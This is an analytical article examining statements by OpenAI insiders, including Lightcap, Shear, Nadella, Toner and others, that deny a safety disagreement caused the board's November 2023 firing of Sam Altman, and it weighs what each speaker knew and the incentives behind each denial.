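# Statements by OpenAI insiders denying that safety disagreement caused the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

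## The November 2023 firing and what "a safety disagreement" could mean

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had the job back by the following Wednesday. The directors said that Altman had not been candid with them but gave no examples, and many people guessed that the cause was a disagreement over AI safety, meaning how to keep AI from doing harm. Several people close to the events then said, in varying terms, that safety was not the reason. They included an executive writing to staff, the interim chief executive, and both old and new directors. Others later addressed the question under oath. How much weight these denials deserve depends on some facts about OpenAI and on what the word "safety" covers.

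### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The research was expensive, so in 2019 the laboratory set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions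 where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

By late 2023 a great deal of money rested on this arrangement. ChatGPT had gained more than 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022, and Microsoft had invested some $13 billion without getting a seat on the board. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, quote OpenAI's own description of the nonprofit from this period: its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". The board also had the job of deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licenses would no longer apply. (OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors now hold ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation, whose directors the nonprofit still appoints.)

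The directors therefore owed their duty to a mission, and that mission was largely about safety. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described it as "primarily" an attempt to build safe AGI and share the benefits. An ordinary company's board protects the owners when it fires a chief executive for misleading it, but OpenAI's directors had no owners to protect in that sense. This makes it harder to distinguish a firing over honesty from a firing over safety at OpenAI than almost anywhere else.

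This prior board had six members. Three were insiders: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors, who did not work at OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had once been larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), commenting on a New York Times report, noted that the directors had been fighting for over a year about who should replace departed members, among other things. A majority required four votes, which came from Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

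### 17 to 22 November

At noon on Friday the 17th Altman joined a video call at the directors' request, and Sutskever told him the board was firing him. Sutskever then called Brockman to say he was off the board too. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) reported this sequence the next day, based on Brockman's post. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had one minute's notice of the announcement. Brockman, whom the board had meant to keep as president, quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of the research director, Jakub Pachocki. On Saturday investors and employees pressed for Altman's return, and talks began. The talks failed on Sunday the 19th, when the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, and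 sent staff a memo defending its decision. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit. Nearly 670 of some 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board reinstated both men and resigned, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. On Wednesday the 22nd Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director kept from the old board.

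### What the board said at the time

The prior board explained the firing in writing twice during those days. In the announcement of 17 November, published by OpenAI (2023), the directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities. This candor explanation has remained the official one. The word "safety" appears twice in the announcement, both times in a description of Murati's duties. The directors neither alleged a safety dispute nor ruled one out. When the Associated Press, O'Brien's news agency, asked what the lack of candor had been about, OpenAI declined to answer.

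The four directors went a little further in their 19 November memo to staff. *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a New York Times story syndicated in Deccan Herald, quotes them as writing that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". They called the firing "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", but again cited no incident.

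The complaint in the memo is partly about what Altman said and partly that the directors could no longer oversee the company on the mission's behalf. This could be a statement about AI risk, but it could equally be what any nonprofit board would write about an executive who withheld financial information from it. The wording doesn't show which reading is correct, and the directors said nothing else that week to clarify it.

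### Why people suspected safety

The suspicion came mostly from who the directors were. Sutskever delivered the news, and Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* described him as the leader of the revolt. The New York Times passage that Willison quoted compared his frustration with an episode in 2021, when a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out. That scientist later formed the rival developer Anthropic. Toner worked on AI policy and joined the board in 2021 with "a stated focus on safety", as Fan and Nguyen quote, and on the long-term risks of AI. Less than two months before the firing, a journalist asked her on stage whether she would really use her power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she demurred, as the journalist recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a movement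 devoted to doing the most good possible, many of whose members worry about disaster from advanced AI. The board then chose Shear, who had publicly favored a "slowdown" in advanced AI work.

Early press reports gave a similar explanation. One unnamed source, whose account Fan and Nguyen repeat, said the clash was cultural, with Altman and Brockman favoring commercialization and Sutskever and his allies favoring the nonprofit mission. Altman had just hosted OpenAI's first developer conference, and days later the company paused new subscriptions to the paid version of ChatGPT because it lacked capacity. Reports emerged on 22 November that, shortly before the firing, staff had raised concerns with the board about a research project called Q*.

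This circumstantial evidence shows that some of the four had a motive to act on safety, but it is little evidence that they did. The safety explanation fits D'Angelo especially poorly. His company was building Poe, a chatbot platform, and he stayed on the board alongside the directors who brought Altman back. Without his vote, the other three would have had only half the board, so an explanation of the firing has to account for him as well as for Toner and Sutskever.

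### Four meanings of one phrase

"Safety disagreement" can mean four different things, so one person can say it caused the firing, another can deny it, and both can be right.

In the narrowest sense, a safety disagreement is a dispute between directors and the chief executive over whether a particular model or feature is safe enough to release. Such a dispute should leave traces, such as a named product, a date and someone's objection, so it is also the easiest kind to deny with confidence.

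A pace dispute is about how fast OpenAI should develop and sell more capable systems, regardless of views on any single release. Most of the early reporting described this kind of dispute. According to Fan and Nguyen, employees also had it in mind when they rejected, in their letter to the board, the argument that OpenAI was moving too rapidly without regard for safety. A pace dispute can last for years without causing a confrontation over any one decision.

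Then there is distrust over safety procedures. Suppose a chief executive tells the board that a model has passed a review by the deployment safety board (DSB), the panel that checked OpenAI's models for risk before release, and the directors find out that it has not. That is a failure of candor and it is a safety matter, and a person describing it afterwards can choose either label. The possibility is a live one. When Altman testified in 2026, an opposing lawyer put it to him that former colleagues and directors had accused him of lying about safety processes, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. (The judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts, and readers of trial coverage need the same reminder.)

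In its broadest sense, a "safety disagreement" could mean doubt that Altman should control AGI at all. OpenAI's founders had already had this worry about Elon Musk, a co-founder who wanted control of the planned for-profit company. Altman testified that this made him "extremely uncomfortable", in part because the founders had not wanted AGI under any one person's control. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported the same testimony. A director could have the same worry about Altman without objecting to any product or timetable, simply by concluding that the board could not supervise him and that this would one day matter enormously.

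Shear's statement about the firing shows how far apart the narrowest and broadest meanings are. After becoming interim CEO, he posted that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Suppose the directors had told him that they had no quarrel with any OpenAI product, but that Altman misled them and they could not leave a man they were unable to oversee in charge of something this dangerous. Shear's phrase would still be true, because there would have been no specific disagreement, yet the danger of AI would be a large part of why they acted. Shear also wrote that the board's reasoning was "completely different", which sounds like a broader denial, though how much broader depends on what the directors had told him.

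It would also be a mistake to assume that every denial leaves room for doubts about trusting Altman with AGI, because then no denial could count against the safety theory and the theory would be empty. Distrust of a chief executive is common and usually has nothing to do with AI. The directors' distrust counts as a safety disagreement, even in the broadest sense, only if their own words or documents from the time link it to AI's risks.

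### Four questions for each speaker

The reliability of a denial depends on how the speaker knew why Altman was fired. Four directors voted to fire him, and each is an authority on his or her own reasons but may be less reliable about the others'. Sutskever, for example, had made his case against Altman in a memo to the independent directors, but they may have voted for different reasons than his. Everyone else was repeating what they had been told, so their denials could be sincere but wrong.

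The next question is which of the four meanings a denial's wording excludes. The answer depends largely on small qualifiers like "specific."

The weight of a denial also depends on what the speaker stood to gain. Managers trying to keep customers, staff and investors calm had good reason to say that OpenAI's technology was not the problem, and many employees had a financial stake in the outcome because a share sale was under way. The incentives of the directors who voted for the firing are less clear. A principled stand against dangerous technology might have made them look better than a falling-out over trust, which would make a denial from them count for more. But critics were already portraying the board as captured by effective altruism (Fan and Nguyen treat those ties as a possible threat to the directors' independence), and a director might have wanted to rebut that charge.

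Last, the consequences of making a false statement depended on the setting. A false late-night post would have brought some embarrassment, while a witness who gave false testimony under oath would have been questioned by a hostile lawyer who had the documents, and could have faced a perjury charge.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over a separate issue. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a profit-making business, with Microsoft's help. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland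 in April and May 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not decide why the board dismissed Altman. Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about the dismissal as evidence of Altman's integrity and commitment to the mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jury answered only two questions on the verdict form, finding that the statute of limitations barred both the trust claim and the enrichment claim. The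 limits were three years and two years, respectively, according to the legal website FindLaw, so the answers depended on what Musk knew well before November 2023. The questions the jury skipped concerned liability for the alleged breach and enrichment, and the remaining defenses, so even a full verdict would have addressed the firing only indirectly.

The testimony is still useful, but a witness who talked about Altman's honesty and never mentioned the dangers of AGI may only have been answering the questions asked. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and they chose their questions for that purpose. The judge had also said, when the lawyers discussed what an AI expert could tell the jury, that existential risk (the possibility of AI destroying humanity) was outside the scope of the trial.

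## Denials during the crisis: Brad Lightcap's memo and Emmett Shear's post

The first two denials came while it was still unclear whether Altman would get his job back, long before anyone testified under oath. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to staff on the morning of Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. Emmett Shear published his post early on Monday the 20th, a few hours after the board made him interim chief executive. Both men had to hold the company together. Neither sat on the board or voted on the firing, so their denials are second-hand, based on what directors had told them.

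### Lightcap's memo to staff

Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that management had since held "multiple conversations with the board" to "better understand the reasons and process behind their decision". Although those conversations were still going on that morning, he wrote that management could "say definitively" that neither malfeasance nor "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" had prompted the firing. He attributed it to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The full text appears in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Reuters also saw the memo, and its report, published by The Star as *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"* (2023), includes the same denial.

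"Definitively" is a strong word for Lightcap to use when he was still trying to understand the board's reasons. He could have been both certain and confused if the directors had told management only what they had not found. A director can quickly say that nobody stole money or leaked data, and a manager can confidently repeat that while knowing little about the actual complaint. Lightcap didn't name or quote the directors he or his colleagues had spoken to.

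There is some reason to think Lightcap was paraphrasing the board loosely. On Friday the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candor, whereas "breakdown in communication" blames neither side. The directors don't seem to have softened their view, since their own memo to staff the day after Lightcap's again blamed Altman's behavior and lack of transparency. So at least one half of Lightcap's account was more favorable to Altman than the board's position was. That doesn't show that the other half, the denial, was wrong, but it does make it risky to treat each word as the board's.

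In Lightcap's denial, "safety" is one of several adjectives attached to "practices", so he was denying that the firing had to do with how OpenAI conducted its safety work, kept its accounts or protected its users' data. Customers and partners worry about these things when a chief executive is suddenly fired. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that his company's first concern had been whether financial misconduct, fraud, security risks or ethical violations lay behind the firing, according to The American Bazaar. Lightcap addressed many of the same concerns. He was telling people that there was no scandal, and he had no particular need to address the separate matter of whether the directors trusted Altman with AGI.

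But "anything related to" is a very broad phrase, and later evidence casts doubt on the denial. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, summarized the evidence from *Musk v. Altman* as an alleged pattern of lying or omission by Altman on several subjects, including OpenAI's safety processes. If that is right, the decision was related to safety practices, at least through what Altman had said about them. Lightcap could answer that the problem was the lying and that the practices themselves were fine. Still, an employee who read his memo that Saturday would hardly have guessed that safety processes were involved. Either the directors hadn't told management about this part of their complaint, or Lightcap didn't think it counted as related to safety practices.

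### Whom Lightcap had to reassure

The rest of the memo is mostly reassurance. Lightcap wrote that the company's position "remains extremely strong", that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership", and that Mira Murati, then interim chief executive, had management's full support. He told staff that they were probably feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear". He also wrote that the company now had a responsibility to several groups, including partners, users and customers.

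Lightcap had reason to worry about all of them. Fortune (2023) collected reports from that weekend. Forbes had heard from anonymous sources of a plan for investors to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing resources, and the New York Times had heard that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new AI company to investors and discussing which former colleagues to bring along. The firing had also put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt, as Today in the Markets noted alongside the memo. Any hint that OpenAI's technology was unsafe would have made each of these problems worse. Lightcap would therefore have wanted to rule out a safety problem whether or not he knew much about the board's reasons, so his denial is weak evidence of what those reasons were.

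The memo also leaned toward Altman. Lightcap told staff that management still shared "your concerns about how the process has been handled". By ruling out misconduct and safety, he left only a failure of communication, which few employees would accept as grounds for firing the most prominent person in their industry. Lightcap may not have intended this, but his denial made the board's decision look arbitrary, which helped the campaign for Altman's return.

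### The two examples

Staff wanted to know what Altman had done. Business Insider reported that week that Sutskever had relayed two examples. In one, Altman had given the same project to two people. In the other, he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. The staff who heard these examples were unconvinced.

Both examples are ordinary office complaints unrelated to the dangers of AI, and they fit Lightcap's mention of a breakdown in communication rather well. They could therefore count in favor of the denials, because the man who had led the revolt talked about management when he had to justify it to a hostile audience.

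Two anecdotes can't represent all of Sutskever's concerns, however, which he had set out to the independent directors in a memo of 52 pages, by Field's account. The directors also had a reason to avoid dwelling on particular incidents. One person told Bloomberg that the board feared an apology over a single incident would make it sound like the sole reason for the firing, when the directors believed the issues were deeper. That report, syndicated in The Star as *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), describes months of deliberation about Altman's "strategic maneuvering" and a perceived lack of transparency toward the directors.

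Still, it is hard to see why the board would have held back a dramatic safety incident if it had one. Most employees had joined a laboratory whose stated purpose was safe AGI, and a story about a dangerous model released against advice would have moved them far more than one about a duplicated project. The directors may have been protecting whoever had brought them the evidence, or following legal advice. But the weak examples make it a little less likely that one alarming event caused the firing, which is the kind of safety disagreement many outsiders were imagining.

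### Shear's postscript

Shear had very little time to learn about the firing before he wrote his post, which Axios printed in full. He wrote that he received a call on Sunday, talked to his family, thought about the offer for "just a few hours" and accepted. He spent the rest of the day speaking with the board, a few major partners and some employees. He published the post at 1 am Pacific time, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*.

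Most of Shear's post is about what he would do next. He wrote that the company had handled the process and communications around the firing "very badly", and he promised to hire an independent investigator to look into everything leading up to it. The denial is in the second of two postscripts, where Shear wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before he took the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and he described the directors' reasoning as "completely different from that". He ended by saying he was "not crazy enough to take this job" without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models".

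That last sentence is only moderate evidence against the pace dispute, the theory that the directors wanted OpenAI to develop and sell its systems more slowly. A board that had just fired one chief executive for selling AI too quickly would be unlikely to promise the next one its support for selling more of it. But a director can support commercializing models and still think the company is doing it too fast. The board was also in a weak bargaining position because other candidates had already turned the job down, reportedly including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO*. Directors who needed someone to accept that night had a strong reason to promise the support a candidate wanted.

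The two denials don't cover the same ground. Set against the four meanings of "safety disagreement", they come out roughly as follows.

| Possible cause | Lightcap, 18 November | Shear, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute over whether a model was safe to release | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| A dispute over the pace of development and sales | Probably ruled out, as a matter of "business" practices | Not ruled out by "specific", but the line about commercializing counts against it |
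| Distrust over what Altman told the board about safety procedures | Ruled out if "anything related to" is literal | Left open |
| Doubt that Altman should control AGI | Left open | Left open, unless "completely different" covers it |

Lightcap made the broader denial, but it was about the company's practices. Shear addressed the directors' reasoning, which is the point in dispute, but qualified his denial. They agree most clearly that the firing was not over a particular product. Neither man denied that the directors might have considered their distrust of Altman important because of what OpenAI was building.

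### The argument from the word "specific"

Commenters on an online forum where AI risk is a main topic noticed the qualifier at once and argued that every qualifier in a statement like this must be there for a reason. If the firing had nothing to do with safety, they reasoned, Shear could have said so, which would have been simpler and more reassuring. He made a weaker claim instead, so they concluded that he presumably couldn't truthfully make the stronger one, and that safety was therefore part of the board's reasoning.

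One commenter extended this idea to explain the board's silence. The commenter guessed that the directors might have had a safety concern that most employees did not share, apart from OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Explaining the concern publicly would then have won nobody back. This guess doesn't fit well with Sutskever's actions, because he co-led that team and by Monday had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

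The argument from "specific" assumes that Shear knew enough to make a broader denial if it were true. When a teacher says that some of the students passed, listeners can usually infer that others failed, because otherwise the teacher would have said that they all passed. But this inference works only if the teacher has marked all the papers. A teacher who had marked only half of them would also say "some", even if nobody had failed. Shear had learned about the board's reasons within a few hours, from people who were explaining very little to anybody. He may have chosen the narrower claim because it was the only one he could vouch for, in which case "specific" reflects the limits of his knowledge and isn't evidence either way about whether safety was involved.

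One commenter objected that the board seemed unlikely to be weighing single words when it had communicated so clumsily all weekend. Someone replied that the words were Shear's and that people expected him to be precise, and the objector conceded the point. Another commenter suggested that Shear was tired and rushed and had put in a word he didn't need. This seems quite plausible, since the word appears in the second postscript of a post he wrote at one in the morning, after a day he compared to drinking from a firehose.

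A plainer explanation of the wording is that Shear was answering a rumor. Bloomberg had reported, citing an unnamed source, that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialization, AI safety and the speed of development, and Silicon UK read the postscript as a direct response to speculation of this kind. The postscript closely matches the rumor, since Shear denied that a disagreement on safety was the reason for the firing and wrote in the next sentence that the board supported commercialization. On this reading, "any specific disagreement" means little more than "any of the disagreements people are talking about".

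The strongest evidence against the forum's argument is in the second half of Shear's sentence. Anyone who reads "specific" as a deliberate hedge has to read "completely different" just as closely, and a careful writer who knew that safety was part of the reasoning would not have added those words. The argument survives if "that" refers only to a specific disagreement, since general distrust of Altman would be completely different from one. But on that reading, the post shows at most that the board acted out of distrust, which the directors had already announced on Friday. The word "specific" leaves a safety motive possible but is not evidence of one.

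### What the board had told Shear

Shear wrote that he had checked the reasoning and that he wanted an independent investigation. His call for an investigation might suggest that he wasn't satisfied with what he had heard, although he mainly wanted it to examine the process. Press reports over the next two days raised more doubt about what he had been told. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that Shear had threatened to quit if the board didn't tell him why it had fired Altman, and inferred that he had accepted the job "completely ignorant" of the company's biggest problem.

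That inference contradicts the post, in which Shear claimed to know at least what kind of reason it was. The Bloomberg report suggests a way to reconcile the two. According to its sources, Shear wanted the board to explain its reasoning to him clearly and in writing. He could have heard a general explanation by phone on Sunday, enough to satisfy him that the dispute wasn't over a dangerous model, and then found that nobody would put the details in writing. The reports support the claim that he wanted a proper statement of the reasons and did not, at the time, have one that satisfied him. They do not support the stronger claim, sometimes repeated since, that he asked the directors for evidence of Altman's wrongdoing and they refused.

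Shear's denial, made in a postscript, would be worthless as evidence if the board had told him nothing. If the board gave him a general account, the postscript is decent evidence of how at least one director described the firing on Sunday 19 November, but poor evidence of anything that director left out.

A report published on Tuesday the 21st suggests what such a general account might have contained. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Axios that no single incident had caused the firing, but that the majority had come to feel they couldn't trust Altman to be fully candid with them. The same person said that the decision wasn't prompted by any massive recent leap in AI capability, which counts against the rumors of a secret breakthrough. But according to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023), the board also saw its primary job as "safely developing ever more capable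 technology", and felt it couldn't do this job if it couldn't trust what Altman was telling it.

If Shear heard something like this, his denial was literally accurate, even though the source said the loss of trust was intolerable because of the need to develop AI safely. It is unclear how much weight that reason deserves, since safe AGI is OpenAI's mission and its directors would naturally describe any serious failing in a chief executive as a threat to it. The source was also anonymous, spoke when the board was under heavy attack, and had an interest in making the board's decision sound principled. Still, the account is the closest thing from that week to a statement of the board's reasoning that went beyond the word "candid", and it fits Shear's postscript better than it fits Lightcap's memo.

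### Shear's views on AI risk

Shear was an unusual person to play down a safety motive. Four months earlier, on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 50% and compared the result to "a universe-destroying bomb", according to Gizmodo. He had also once posted that he would prefer permanent Nazi rule to a 50% chance of losing everything of value. In *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*, Henshall (2023) noted that Shear had spoken publicly about existential risk several times, and judged that his post about the firing had addressed the speculation "without giving much away".

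Given these views, Shear would have recognized a safety argument if the directors had made one, and would probably have respected it. He was not averse to the idea that a board might fire a chief executive to protect the world from AI. In this respect, his denial deserves more credit than Lightcap's.

His reputation also gave him a reason to issue the denial. Gizmodo assumed that the board had picked Shear for his fear of AI, and many employees may have thought the same. (The board also approached Friedman and Wang, neither of whom was known for wanting to slow AI down, which suggests that it didn't require this fear in a candidate.) Staff had greeted the news of his appointment with an obscene emoji. To keep them, he needed to show that he hadn't come to shut down their work, and he did so in the last two sentences of his post. The two considerations conflict, and it is hard to say which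 was stronger.

Altman's return ended Shear's tenure after about 55 hours. Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" and that it was the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders". *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* (Taylor, 2023) quoted the remark in full. Shear evidently thought that how the crisis ended mattered for safety, which is a separate question from why it began. He may have meant that an OpenAI with Altman and some nonprofit oversight was safer than the likely alternative, in which nearly the whole staff moved to Microsoft.

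The remark is slight evidence against the broadest safety theory. If the directors had persuaded Shear that Altman was too dangerous to be in charge of AGI, he would have found it hard to call Altman's return the safest outcome, or to say that it pleased him. But they may have told him this without persuading him, or he may have been describing a defeat as favorably as he could. Shear does not appear to have given a fuller public account of the board's reasons since then, so the postscript remains his main statement on the subject.

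### Nadella's testimony

Nadella's later testimony indicates how little the board had explained to people outside it. He was chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and spent that weekend in contact with directors, Altman and Murati. On 11 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that he had been unable to get clear answers from board members about the specifics of their decision. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* also reported his suggestion that there may have been "jealousies". Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft CEO Says He Was Never Given 'Clarity'* reported that he had asked for a reason and never received a full explanation.

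Nadella did receive some explanation, but People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* quotes him telling the court that "it just didn't sort of suffice", given that Altman was chief executive of a company Microsoft had invested in and was deeply partnered with. He may have heard little more than the public statement about candor. His talk of jealousy looks like an attempt to supply the missing explanation, and Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* quotes him as saying only that there "may have been" some jealousy.

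Microsoft was a defendant in the case, and Nadella had sided with Altman during the crisis, so it suited him to portray the board as amateurs who couldn't justify themselves. But he had no obvious reason to pretend that he didn't know why they had acted. He neither denied that safety was involved nor gave evidence that it was, though his testimony does make confident statements by other people outside the board less credible. If the head of Microsoft couldn't find out the specifics by asking directors, Lightcap is unlikely to have had them after one night.

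The board did explain its reasons to at least one executive, Murati. While the directors were settling on Shear, she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She described the incoming chief executive as a "rando twitch guy". According to Field, she also told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, and that they just didn't want his "hand on agi". Murati already knew more than Nadella, because she had supplied some of the complaints against Altman.

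That phrase comes from a private message that didn't need to reassure customers or staff, written the same night as Shear's postscript. It is Murati's shorthand and may not be a director's wording. Because OpenAI's whole purpose is to build AGI, the phrase could also simply mean that the directors didn't want Altman in charge. But it is closer to the broadest kind of safety disagreement than anything in the two public denials, and it is consistent with Shear's denial.

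## What the directors who fired Altman said: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo

Lightcap and Shear had to rely on what directors told them, but Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo cast three of the four votes to fire Altman. Toner has explained the decision in posts, a newspaper interview, a podcast and a deposition. McCauley kept quiet until she wrote an article with Toner in May 2024, and she later gave a deposition. D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board and has said almost nothing in public about his vote.

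### Toner's resignation post

Toner officially left the board on the evening of 29 November 2023, US time, and announced it in five posts on X. In the third, Toner (2023) wrote, "Our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." She added that, despite speculation, "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

In that second sentence, Toner denied only a dispute over pace. A director who thought Altman had misled the board about safety reviews, or who doubted that he should control AGI, could honestly have written it. The word "safety" appears only in the last post, where Toner wrote that she would continue her work on AI policy, safety and security.

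The first sentence used almost the same words as the directors' memo to staff ten days earlier. Toner kept the point about supervision but dropped the accusation against Altman, whom she didn't mention. The repetition could mean that the directors had a settled view of what had gone wrong, or that they had found a phrase they considered safe to use in public. One reply, which got nearly as many likes as her opening post, asked how she had "managed to say literally nothing" in five parts.

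Toner also wrote "we", so her denial covers three other people's motives as well as her own.

### "Not about AI safety"

In an interview with the Wall Street Journal on 7 December, Toner declined to discuss specifics but said the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* drew the same contrast from the interview.

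This is the broadest denial from any of the independent directors, and people who reject the safety theory have good reason to cite it. But both outlets paraphrased it, so readers can't check its wording for qualifiers as they can with Shear's postscript. Trust and safety also aren't clearly separate explanations, because Toner did not say what the board distrusted Altman about. In the words Robison quoted directly, the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

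Toner also said that in the days after the firing, an OpenAI lawyer told her the decision might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organization) if she didn't resign at once. She replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, which was a defensible position under OpenAI's structure. Few people would say this about an ordinary software company. The remark suggests that Toner weighed the firing against the consequences of AGI, although it isn't evidence of what Altman had done to provoke it.

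Critics treated this way of thinking as the whole explanation. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Even Robison, in the article that relayed Toner's denial, wrote that the movement's caution about building AGI "appeared to be at the core of the clash". Toner therefore had an obvious reason to avoid the word "safety", which would have confirmed the story that a few ideologues had nearly wrecked the company. Citing a "lack of trust" was also risky, because it invited demands for proof, and a public accusation of lying could have led to a defamation claim. But she could put off those demands by declining to give details, while the charge of an ideological coup was already damaging her reputation. On balance, her incentives in December favored a denial, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight than a first-hand statement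 normally deserves.

### Why the directors gave no examples

By then the directors had gone three weeks without publicly describing anything Altman had done. Two journalists reconstructed the crisis from interviews with insiders: Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal and Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*. Their accounts suggest that the directors kept quiet because some of their evidence had come from executives who still worked for Altman, rather than to hide a safety scare.

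*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says that Murati expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to directors, and that she, Toner and Sutskever began to document what he did. In Hagey's account, the directors felt unable to reveal how much they had relied on Murati. According to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, Hao's book, which draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, also describes Murati taking complaints about Altman's management to the board.

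At one meeting after the firing, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. Murati had supplied some of the evidence the executives were demanding, but Toner later testified, as Field reported, that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, and did not grasp that her own support would have legitimized it.

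Legal caution would have pushed the directors the same way. They had just accused a famous executive of a lack of candor, and the lawyer's warning to Toner shows that they also had to think about their own liability. The new board then announced an independent review, which Toner mentioned in her resignation posts. When she eventually gave a long interview, she noted that it was her first since the review had closed.

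These reasons explain only part of the silence, because the directors could have told employees about some of the incidents they later described without exposing Murati or Sutskever as a source. Toner had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and the board had discovered Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund by asking questions. The directors more likely thought that each incident sounded minor alone, which would fit the report that they feared an apology over a single one. Toner later said that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any incident.

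Toner and McCauley have since given examples in the press and under oath, and neither has described a dangerous model or a hidden breakthrough. If the directors had been hiding one alarming event, it should have come out by now.

### The podcast and the *Economist* article

Toner gave her examples on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast released on 28 May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that she disputed that a technological advance had frightened the board. She blamed years of Altman "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright. She said all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them, which was "a completely unworkable place to be in as a board".

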